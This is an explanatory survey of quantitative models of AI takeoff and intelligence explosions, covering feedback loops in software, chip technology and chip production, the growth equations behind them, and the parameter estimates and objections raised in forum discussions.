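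All of this assumes that companies can make good use of AI that can do only part of a job. Davidson gives a hypothetical case where they can't. The economy consists of 100 basic tasks and every job requires 90 of them, but reorganising a job around AI is worthwhile only once AI can do 80 of the 90. Companies would then start to automate most jobs only shortly before AI could do them completely. Davidson allows for this by choosing a smaller gap between 20% and 100% automation, which shortens takeoff but leaves less time for partial automation to help.

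Another weakness is that the model's list of tasks never changes. If people invent new kinds of work that AI can't do, automating every task from 2020 would not be full automation. Davidson answers that tasks left to people become more valuable in the model as AI takes over the others, which has much the same effect as adding new ones. A user who expects many new human tasks can make ρ more negative, so that unautomated tasks hold back the rest more. Davidson accepts that the objection still has some force.

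The model also simplifies by assuming that the tasks AI can do depend only on the effective compute used to train it. It does not separately include training data or the simulated environments in which AI practises. Davidson says that including them could lengthen or shorten takeoff, depending on how quickly developers can obtain more.

Davidson added an option that lets AI partly make up for less training by thinking longer, because OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. With the central settings, the option brought full automation forward by about five years.

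Later evidence suggests that the default for software progress was too cautious. Davidson expected software efficiency to grow at a rate of 31%, or about 1.4-fold a year, after the wake-up and before counting any help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold, which is about 2.5-fold a year. This doesn't show that the returns to software research are higher than 1.25, because research effort may also have grown faster than Davidson assumed. The GPT-2 figure also measures progress at a modest, fixed level of ability, and progress towards full automation could be slower.

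The model's estimate of chip progress depends heavily on which research counts as relevant. The model starts from the whole semiconductor industry's research budget, about $80 billion in 2022. Research aimed specifically at AI chips cost far less, so extra money and AI labour could multiply it much faster. But designers can't improve existing types of chip forever, and a new type of computing would need research across a wider field, including materials science. Davidson concludes that the model may underestimate chip progress in the short term and overestimate it in the long term.

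The response to the wake-up may also be too slow. If growth in annual spending on chip research suddenly jumped from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending would take about eight years to start growing by 10% a year, because most of the total comes from decades of earlier research. A one-off doubling of the budget would have a faster effect, but the model doesn't include one. Davidson calls the model's investment assumptions "hacky" because they aren't based on what companies and governments stand to gain.

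Delays, however, would slow takeoff. The model assumes that people use AI as soon as it is capable, and that workers whose tasks it takes over move to other tasks at once. Davidson expects short delays in AI research and chip production, where products don't need public acceptance and face less regulation than in most industries. Even so, Davidson judged that takeoff would generally last about 30% longer than in the simulations, because of these delays and because the model omits some of the work of developing AI, such as gathering data.

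## Models in which better software alone drives acceleration

In the compute-centric framework, software research, chip research and spending all speed up together. Several later models include only the software loop, because it can run much faster than the others.

Chan and colleagues make the current case for this approach. They accept that more or better hardware could also drive an intelligence explosion, but they concentrate on software for the near term. AI is quickly getting better at AI research, and a company can use an improved system in that research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements typically take years of manufacturing and construction. The focus on software therefore depends on the empirical claim that hardware responds slowly to advances in AI.

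Chan and colleagues think the software feedback loop may differ from the long-standing one between chips and chip design, because AI replaces people in a growing share of research tasks, so each software advance speeds up more of the work. Once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at today's pace would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

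Besides harder ideas and tasks that resist automation, a shortage of chips for experiments or data for training could slow the loop. Some steps also take a long time. A training run, for example, can last three months or more, although developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues judge that automation has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point.

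### Full automation with a fixed stock of chips

The simplest model comes from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Forethought published in March 2025. The model begins when AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, so research labour is proportional to software efficiency.

These assumptions lead to a growth equation in a few steps. Let S be software efficiency and R all the software research ever done. As in Davidson's earlier framework, the returns to research, r, connect the two:

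S = constant × R^r

The percentage growth of S is therefore r times the percentage growth of R:

(dS/dt) / S = r × (dR/dt) / R

AI does all the new research, so dR/dt is proportional to S. The formula for S also means that R is proportional to S^(1/r). Substituting both gives

(dS/dt) / S = constant × S^(1 − 1/r)

The exponent is positive if r is above the usual threshold of 1. If r is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and the growth rate rises by about 41% each time software efficiency doubles. This is the equation from Chan and colleagues with λ set to 1, which means doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress.

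The model includes a software loop but no chip technology, chip production or economic loop. Eth and Davidson hold the chip supply constant to find out whether software improvements alone could drive acceleration. They are not predicting that companies would stop buying chips.

### Adding a starting speed and a ceiling

The equation shows whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it is at the start or where it ends. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add both. They also separate two inputs to research, the labour of AI researchers, L, and the computation available for experiments, C. Leaving out constants that only set the units, their equation is

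dS/dt = (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

Here α measures the importance of labour relative to experiments, while λ and β have the same roles as in Chan and colleagues' equation. L is again proportional to S, and C is constant, so the growth rate becomes

(dS/dt) / S = constant × S^(λα − β)

Progress accelerates if λα is larger than β. Davidson and Houlden define r as λα/β, so the threshold is still r = 1. They write λα as p, which makes the exponent p × (1 − 1/r), or p times the exponent in the simpler model. Their median estimate of p is 0.3, so fixed experimental resources and crowding among researchers make any acceleration much weaker for a given r.

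Multiplying L and C together also means that extra labour always helps, however scarce the computation for experiments becomes. Davidson and Houlden call this an important assumption, and researchers disagree about whether it holds.

The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. They get the first doubling time by dividing three months by the initial speed-up from full automation. The equation then determines how much shorter or longer each later doubling is. After every doubling, the simulation subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software can improve no further.

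Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. In their equation, this 900-fold increase in labour speeds up progress only about 15-fold. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because they partly duplicate one another's work.

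Surveys give similar figures. Five AI researchers who considered the same scenario expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this average to a tenfold speed-up in software, because they credit software with half of recent progress. The five researchers' answers about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, imply a 28-fold gain. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made many of the easy improvements.

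Their definition of full automation also compensates for the missing chip loops. If the simulation began with much weaker AI, software progress could take years to build up, and growth in computing power, which the model leaves out, would matter a great deal over that time. If it began with much stronger AI, a large part of the explosion would already have happened.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling on software progress by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and they assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28 operations. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. They guess that software could become 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, for example by learning from far more data, studying only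 relevant material and sharing what one copy learns with all the others.

Such gains would be far larger than any on record, and the estimate is mostly guesswork. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

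Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times, drawing each setting at random from a range:

| Setting | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They draw r and p separately instead of drawing λ, α and β, because historical data on research effort and progress provide better evidence about r than about its components.

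With the median settings, nearly all of the extra speed comes from the initial jump. The exponent is only 0.05, so each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 3.5%. At that rate, software would have to double 20 times for the growth rate to double. But r falls from 1.2 to 1 once software has improved by about two orders of magnitude, a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, and progress then starts to slow. The loop is much stronger if r starts at 2.5, because the growth rate then initially doubles with every five or six doublings of software. Across all the runs, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone fits more than three years of AI progress into one.

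Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants. One allows for the time it takes to train new models. If software progress becomes twice as fast, training must take half as long to keep up, so developers use one doubling of software efficiency to shorten training runs. Software efficiency then has to double six times instead of five before the pace of progress doubles, which barely changes the results.

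The other variant begins before full automation and increases AI's contribution over five years, while available computation grows 4,096-fold. This variant therefore includes a growing chip supply, but that growth is an assumption of the model and does not respond to AI progress.

The main version holds chip supply constant and leaves out the other three loops. Davidson and Houlden call constant computing power a "conservative" assumption and think computing power will probably keep growing. They therefore present the omission as a simplification that makes the model underestimate the speed of progress.

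### AI 2027: a forecast from milestone to milestone

Kokotajlo and Lifland used a different method for the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. They set out milestones from a superhuman coder through a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each gap between milestones, they estimated how long today's human researchers would need to cross it without help from AI, and how much AI would speed up research at the start and end of the gap.

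Suppose people working without AI would need ten years to get from one milestone to the next. If AI makes research five times as fast at the first milestone and 20 times as fast at the second, and the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each equal step of progress between them, reaching the second milestone takes about 13 months.

This forecast includes the software loop, because the AI at each milestone helps to build the next. It assumes no growth in computing power and has no other loop. As Davidson and Houlden point out, it relies less on estimates of the returns to research and more on judgements about how long people would take. Kokotajlo and Lifland used r in part of the forecast, but they calculated it from their own estimate of the time needed for the first gap. Their values, between about 1.6 and 2.8, are therefore not independent evidence that the returns are above 1.

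### The AI Futures Model: coding and research taste

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model treats coding and research taste as separate skills, while Davidson and Houlden combine them. AI that is good at coding lets a company run experiments faster. AI with good research taste picks better research directions and experiments, and learns more from the results.

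In this model, AI automates coding first. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of a company's coding tasks, until it reaches a milestone called the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Before then, the tasks left to people limit the gains from automating the others more than in Davidson's framework, because the model sets ρ at −2 instead of −0.5.

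According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version used METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon" on coding tasks to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. A time horizon is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR considers the model far too sensitive to these measurements. Changing one setting, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since revised the model and reports slightly shorter timelines.

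Even unlimited coding labour can speed up research by only a limited amount. The model assumes that 100 times as much coding labour is only about ten times as useful, because adding programmers in parallel helps less than making each one faster. It then combines coding labour with the computation available for experiments, and a shortage of either limits how much the other helps. The modellers are very uncertain about the limit. Their 90% range for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times the starting speed.

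Taste gets around the limit by raising the value of each experiment rather than the number of experiments. *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated draft of a takeoff simulation, has a simple model of taste that starts with 10,000 possible experiments. A research team with taste T picks T of them at random and runs the one with the largest expected efficiency gain for the time it takes. If the values of the experiments were spread evenly between 0 and 100, a team with a taste of 1 would get an average of 50, a team with a taste of 4 would get 80, and a team with a taste of 9 would get 90. In the draft, a few experiments are far better than the rest, so good taste is worth more than in this example. AI can speed up designing, programming and analyzing an experiment in this simulation, but not running it.

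The AI Futures Model uses a more general formula:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

Experiment throughput is the rate at which the company completes experiments. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the top researcher in a thousand has a taste of 3.7. As effective compute grows, AI gains taste, and it replaces the researchers it surpasses. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, the company no longer needs people for AI research.

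Taste can in principle sustain the software loop with no extra chips and no improvement in coding. Suppose experiment throughput stays constant, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles taste m times. Taste is then proportional to S^m, and the growth rate is

(dS/dt) / S = constant × S^(m − β)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β. With the model's median settings, m is about 0.25 and β is about 0.32, so taste alone does not make progress accelerate. Each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

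The modellers estimated m from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other skills, which may be a poor guide to research taste. The model also applies the formula to abilities far beyond any human researcher's. If three standard deviations above the median give a taste of about 3.7, nine give a taste of about 50. A survey with 12 responses roughly supports the formula within the human range, but no one has tested it above that range. The model does reduce the gains as taste approaches an upper limit.

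It is also uncertain whether research taste improves with effective compute alone. Researchers develop much of their judgement by seeing how experiments turn out, and that knowledge becomes less useful as the field moves on. If AI has to learn in the same way, a shortage of chips for experiments would also slow improvements in its taste.

### Chips in the AI Futures Model

Unlike the *AI 2027* forecast, the AI Futures Model includes growing computing power. The modellers set the growth path in advance and divide the total in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. METR's model uses a similar path, with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth then slows from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058.

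Because computing power follows a path set by calendar date, the length of takeoff depends on when it begins. One user made a small change to the time-horizon setting, which delayed the Automated Coder and increased the time from that milestone to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. The modellers then delayed the Automated Coder to the same date by changing a different setting, and takeoff took just as long. They attribute most of the increase to slower growth in computing power at the later date. If better AI could increase the supply of chips, a late start would matter less.

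The AI Futures Model therefore computes the software loop but takes chip supply as an input. It leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which the modellers believe makes it underestimate the chance of a takeoff shorter than ten years. Lifland corrects for this by judgement, raising the probability of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. He does so partly because these loops, though slower than software research, could make a substantial difference within a year. This reasoning conflicts somewhat with the case for studying software alone, which depends on chip supply responding too slowly to matter.

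### METR's simpler model

METR's model of February 2026 is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 settings instead of 33. It forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research, and METR does not intend it as a forecast of the takeoff that follows. Better software raises f, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the extra research then improves the software further:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

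METR specifies, as inputs, how human labour, L, and computing power, C, change over time. It assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.

The share f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Once f is high, the tasks left to people shrink in proportion to (C × S)^(−v), where v measures how quickly gains in effective compute automate more tasks. With people and chips held constant, the growth rate of software is then

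(dS/dt) / S = constant × S^(vα − β)

Each of these models therefore has the same kind of growth equation when chips are fixed, and they differ in how better software adds to research:

| Model | How better software adds to research | Exponent on S | Value with the modellers' settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | More AI researchers | 1 − 1/r | Positive if r is above 1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | More AI labour, with a fixed amount of computation for experiments | λα − β | 0.05 at the median |
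| AI Futures Model, taste alone | Better choice of experiments | m − β | −0.07 at the median |
| METR, near full automation | Fewer tasks left to people | vα − β | −0.98 to −0.07 |

The exponents in the last column follow from the published settings. A positive exponent means that the software loop accelerates without more chips. The signs are easier to compare than the sizes, because the models measure software efficiency in different ways. In METR's model, the loop does not accelerate without more chips under any combination of settings within METR's ranges.

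METR chose conservative values for several of its assumptions, including that people always keep some of the tasks. Its model has no chip technology, chip production or economic loop, and METR lists the missing economic feedback among the model's limitations. The model also has no separate variable for research taste, which is the main reason METR does not use it to forecast takeoff. If AI with superhuman taste made research many times more efficient, progress after automation could be much faster than in the model.

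Even so, most of METR's simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035, because computing power keeps growing and people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Very rapid AI progress would therefore not show that the software loop can accelerate on its own.

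## The 2025 analysis of three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) examines what would happen if better software alone couldn't keep AI progress accelerating, but AI also designed better chips and helped to build more of them. Unlike Davidson's compute-centric framework, it treats chip production as a separate loop. The analysis uses rough probabilities and scenarios instead of a simulation.

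The 2025 analysis separates the two chip loops by the kind of work involved, so research that lets an existing factory make more chips counts as chip technology rather than chip production.

### How the loops combine

In a software explosion, AI's improvements to software alone are enough to make progress rapid and accelerating. An AI-technology explosion requires AI to improve both software and chip technology. A full-stack explosion also requires AI and robots to build more chips. Other combinations are possible, but Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first, followed by chip technology and then chip production, with the earlier loops still running. Even if software progress has stalled, a new chip design allows further gains from software written specially for it.

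The other two explosions could still happen if the software loop is weak, because the returns to research add up when loops combine. Suppose that doubling all past software research makes software 1.5 times as efficient, so r is about 0.6, and that doubling chip research does the same for chips. Neither loop would accelerate alone. But effective compute is the product of the two efficiencies, so doubling both kinds of research raises it about 2.3-fold. The combined r is about 1.2, above the threshold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues develop the mathematics of combined loops in their 2026 paper.

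Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect an AI-technology explosion to be less sudden than a software explosion. They are comparing a world where software alone is enough for an explosion with one where it isn't. In the second world, the extra loop still speeds up progress, but acceleration has to wait for new chips.

### Why AI would take over software research first

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, chip research next and chip production last. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI developers can generate all the training data they need and have direct access to their own staff's working methods. Software improvements also take effect soonest, so developers who want fast progress have the strongest reason to automate software research.

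Chip research, as the paper defines it, is also purely cognitive work. But much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside chip companies, where AI developers can't easily collect it. The tasks are more varied, and researchers must test many ideas with physical experiments, which makes it harder to give AI automatic feedback.

Chip production includes mining, transport, construction and factory work. Automating all of it would require advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly compared with other areas of AI.

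Production could speed up somewhat before then. *The Industrial Explosion*, a follow-up essay, describes a phase in which AI directs human workers and raises their productivity to near or above that of today's best workers. This phase requires only cognitive ability from AI, so it would probably come before fully autonomous robot factories. It would also end sooner, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

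### Chip layout and lithography machines

Chip layout, the arrangement of a chip's circuits on silicon, is more like software than most chip research is. Programs can check much of a layout automatically, and factories can often start printing a new design without delay. AI could therefore speed up progress in layout fairly early.

AI systems can already do some of this work, though not reliably. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six AI agents on 33 tasks that run from a written specification to a finished layout. Only 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analogue ones met the requirements. The agents had trouble anticipating how one design stage would affect another, and sometimes lost a working design while trying to improve it.

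Companies are also trying to overcome the shortage of training data. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an investment analysis in Chinese, notes that most real designs remain inside chip companies, as the 2025 argument would predict. But AI developers can work with those companies. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the chip-design software company Synopsys are building a specialised model to operate the design tools. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom finished designing a chip called Jalapeño in about nine months, instead of the usual 18 to 24. It is unclear how much of that saving came from AI.

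Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, are much harder to fit into the order. ASML's research on them counts as chip technology because it is cognitive work. But a better machine is useful only after the physical work of building it at ASML and installing it at a chipmaker. In a LessWrong discussion of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a reader pointed out that such improvements often require new factories, and one of the authors agreed.

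ASML already struggles to make enough machines. Shilov (2026) writes in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that demand is likely to exceed ASML's supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers are eager to place orders for 2030. If AI designed a better machine tomorrow, ASML would still need the capacity to build it. ASML expects AI's effect on chipmaking to unfold over 10 to 15 years, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold*. That is one manufacturer's forecast, and AI that could do all of ASML's research might shorten the period considerably.

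### The chances of acceleration

Davidson and colleagues call AI progress accelerating if each advance of a given size, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. They give these "very rough" probabilities that progress would accelerate once AI does all the relevant work:

| Loop | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance in combination with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
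| Software | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

The figure for software is based on estimates of r both above and below 1. Forethought cites 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for a group of general problem-solving programs. These estimates all measure efficiency. Greater capability also makes AI a better researcher, which raises r, but a shortage of computation for experiments lowers it.

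For chip technology, Forethought starts from Davidson's earlier estimate that r is about 5 when it covers all research inputs, including equipment. The note then makes several adjustments:

1. Cognitive labour makes up perhaps 60% of the inputs, which reduces r to 3.
2. Extra computing power lets developers run more AI researchers and also train better ones, which doubles r to 6.
3. Chip researchers will find the easier improvements first, which reduces r to about 4.
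4. Some experts believe that today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, which reduces r further, though probably not below 1.

Forethought does not calculate the 65% probability from r, and each adjustment is a guess. The probability may therefore seem low for an estimate this far above 1.

In chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles output, so r is about 1 if robots can do all the work. It rises above 1 if the robots also help to improve robot technology. Scarce raw materials could push it below 1, but innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages.

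If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of the software and chip technology loops accelerates on its own would be about 83%, and including chip production would raise it to about 97%. Forethought's lower figures of 75% and 90% fit its view that the loops will tend to succeed or fail together. For instance, both chip loops weaken if extra computation does little to make AI more intelligent, and all three weaken if extra intelligence does little for research.

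These probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower. These obstacles probably matter most for chip production, because a government can delay a mine or a factory more easily than a new algorithm.

In a forum thread on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the commenter OscarD questions whether acceleration is the right thing to estimate, because progress could slow steadily and still be extremely fast, or accelerate only briefly before levelling off. OscarD would rather know when the transition to AI-driven research begins, how long it lasts, and when and at what level progress flattens out.

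### Room for growth

The further each loop is from its physical limits, the longer progress could keep accelerating. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, chip technology by 6 and chip production by 5.

The software figure is based on the same comparison with human learning as the ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's model. Forethought assumed a training run of 10^29 operations, ten times as large as in that model, so matching the brain's efficiency would save five orders of magnitude instead of four. Adding the same 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

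Davidson and Houlden built up the estimate for improvements on the brain from separate guesses:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better study material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the strengths of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
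| Better basic learning methods | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination among copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

The largest item assumes that the brain would benefit from far more data, as language models do. The brain has around 10^14 connections but, if it takes in one piece of data a second, it takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. By a rule of thumb for language models, a network of that size should train on about 2 × 10^15 pieces. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a quite different rule.

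In the LessWrong discussion, another reader called the software estimate implausible. The reader argued that evolution has had a long time to optimise how children learn in their first years, so better schooling would save little of the total. One author agreed that the figure "seems like a lot" but answered that the objection didn't address the shortage of data. A different commenter pointed out that some new algorithms bring larger gains on larger problems, so their benefit can't be expressed as a single number.

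For chip technology, Forethought measures how many operations a chip can perform per joule, which is about 10^13 today. Improvements to the current type of chip might raise this 200-fold, or about two orders of magnitude. Going further would require new kinds of chip, which could approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit. The limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per operation, that is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, or 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's level. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit.

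The figure for chip production is also based on energy. Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that their share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these could increase the energy available to AI chips 300,000-fold, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's output in space would add nine more.

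The LessWrong discussion also raised a problem with measuring chip progress by energy, since the price of chips currently limits AI more than the price of electricity does. Cheaper manufacturing could bring large gains that the estimate for chip technology leaves out. The authors accepted this but defended their combined total, which depends only on the available energy, the operations per joule and the intelligence that software gets from each operation.

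OscarD considers the estimate for chip production well founded because scientists know how much energy the sun emits. OscarD calls the other two estimates, for software and chip design, "super speculative". Landauer's limit is also well-established physics, but nobody knows how close engineers can get to it. The software estimate isn't based on a comparable physical law, and it accounts for about half of the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth.

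If each 1,000-fold increase in effective compute keeps bringing an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, software has room for about four such advances, and each chip loop has room for about two. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that progress could become about 100 times as fast as in recent years, with effective compute doubling every day or so. Part of their evidence is that fruit fly populations, and therefore the number of fruit fly brains, can double within days. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast behind *AI 2027*, replied in the thread with OscarD that such examples show what is possible but don't rule out something faster.

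### The gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways these loops could play out, all of which they find fairly plausible.

In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops together are too weak to accelerate progress, so the explosion depends on building more chips. Because factories take years to build, the explosion begins at about the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024. Progress then speeds up until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. Software-only models cannot produce this scenario because progress in them slows down when the software loop is weak.

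In the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion raises effective compute about 1,000-fold and then fades. Some time later, AI starts to drive progress in chip technology, and perhaps chip production, slowly at first and eventually extremely fast. During the lull, people could easily conclude that the explosion was over.

The rapid scenario begins with a software explosion of at least six orders of magnitude, which takes only months. The resulting AI finds much quicker ways to make chips and build factories, so the chip design and chip production loops take over before progress noticeably slows. This scenario depends on AI being able to speed up physical work, and there is less evidence that it can do this than that it can write software.

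Even the rapid scenario is slower than the "fast takeoff" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, which would last minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues think such a fast takeoff is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes about three months.

### Who would control each explosion

A software explosion would favour whoever already has the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Most of the chips and leading developers are in the United States, so the explosion would most likely happen there. If the leading company pulled far enough ahead, power could end up with a single country or even a single company, whose leaders might use AI to stage a coup.

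In an AI-technology explosion, the same owners would depend on suppliers in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. ASML, for example, could influence the pace of progress by choosing which customers to supply first.

A full-stack explosion would spread power further, to mining, construction and energy companies. It would favour countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, which have a strong industrial base and relatively permissive regulation. Authoritarian governments might also have an advantage if they can make their countries save and invest a larger share of income.

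In the rapid scenario, one company might have vastly better AI before the chip loops begin, and could use it to take control of suppliers or replace them. Power is therefore more likely to be spread widely if the software explosion is small or never happens.

### Why three loops?

Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary". Within software, they could have separated training new models from quicker improvements to existing ones. Chip design, lithography research and basic materials science could each be a separate loop. Chip production could also be split, because assembling a factory from finished parts takes much less time than making the machines that make those parts.

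These divisions matter because a loop might move only as fast as its slowest part. Davidson and colleagues doubt that it would. They expect AI to automate the quick parts first, and the resulting progress to help shorten the slow ones. They also think the slow parts contribute only a little in many cases, and give materials science as an example.

That second reason doesn't apply to lithography, because Davidson and colleagues list ASML's research among the main sources of progress in chip technology. In a model with a separate loop for lithography, chip technology might therefore improve quickly through new designs, then again much later through new machines.

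Another objection is that the chip production loop may be too narrow. The reader who raised the point about ASML expects a full-stack explosion to look partly like growth of the whole economy, since more chips would at least require more energy, but still expects automation aimed specifically at chip production to provide most of the acceleration. The authors agreed with this too. But their analysis has no economic loop, so it does not establish how quickly the money for new factories and power plants would arrive.

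## Models that join software, chips and the wider economy

The 2025 analysis linked software, chip design and chip factories, but it had no economic loop and relied on rough probabilities. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put software research, chip research and the rest of the economy into one set of equations and worked out the conditions under which growth accelerates. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising until output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time.

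### Two technologies that help each other

The simplest case has two technologies, software and hardware, and AI does all the research on both. Let S be the efficiency of software and H the efficiency of chips. If either one doubles, the same number of chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort in both fields is proportional to S × H. The innovation equation that Chan and colleagues use, with λ set to 1, then gives these growth rates:

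(dS/dt) / S = constant × S × H × S^(−β_S)

(dH/dt) / H = constant × S × H × H^(−β_H)

For example, if β_S is 1.25 and β_H is 2, the returns to research are 0.8 for software and 0.5 for hardware. Both are below the threshold of 1, so neither loop can keep accelerating alone. If chips never improved, each doubling of software efficiency would cut its growth rate by about 16%, and if software never improved, each doubling of chip efficiency would halve its growth rate.

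Now suppose both loops run together, with software efficiency initially growing by 16% a year and chip efficiency by 10%. When chips have become twice as efficient, software has become about three times as efficient. Software's growth would have slowed to 12% on its own, but the better chips double the research effort, which raises that growth to 24%. Chip efficiency growth would have slowed to 5% on its own, but the better software raises it to 15%. Both technologies are therefore improving about 50% faster than at the start.

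This works because better chips let more AI researchers work on software without using up the easy software ideas, and better software does the same for chip research. In this case, growth is explosive if r_S + r_H is above 1, and the sum is 1.3.

The general version of the model allows any number of technologies and any pattern of links between them. It starts from a table of how much an advance in each technology speeds up progress in every other. For the example above, the table is:

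| | If software is 1% better | If chips are 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress (dS/dt) rises by | 0.75% | 1% |
| Chip progress (dH/dt) rises by | 1% | 0% |

According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This is the factor by which the table eventually multiplies any mix of improvements each time it is applied. Here it is about 1.44, but it would be 0.75 without the two links between software and chips.

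### Adding the rest of the economy

The full model adds the production of goods and services, as well as general research, meaning research on everything except AI software and chips. In Davidson's 2023 framework, AI could not speed up general research.

With these additions, growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / (1 − α) > 1

The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
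|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services |
| f_S, f_H, f_A | Share of tasks that AI does in software research, hardware research and general research |
| r_S, r_H, r_A | Returns to research in the same three fields |
| α | Share of output that pays for capital, such as buildings and machines, so that workers receive 1 − α |

The condition comes from tracing the effects of an increase in AI labour through the economy. AI labour is the product of software efficiency, hardware efficiency and the amount invested in chips. Suppose AI labour rises by 1% while the number of people stays the same.

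In production, output eventually rises by f_Y percent. Chip investment grows in step with output, so the stock of chips also rises by f_Y percent. In software research, effort rises by f_S percent, which makes software f_S × r_S percent better. Hardware research works the same way. General research raises productivity by f_A × r_A percent. Output rises by more than productivity because people invest part of the gain in machines, which raise output again. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for this extra investment.

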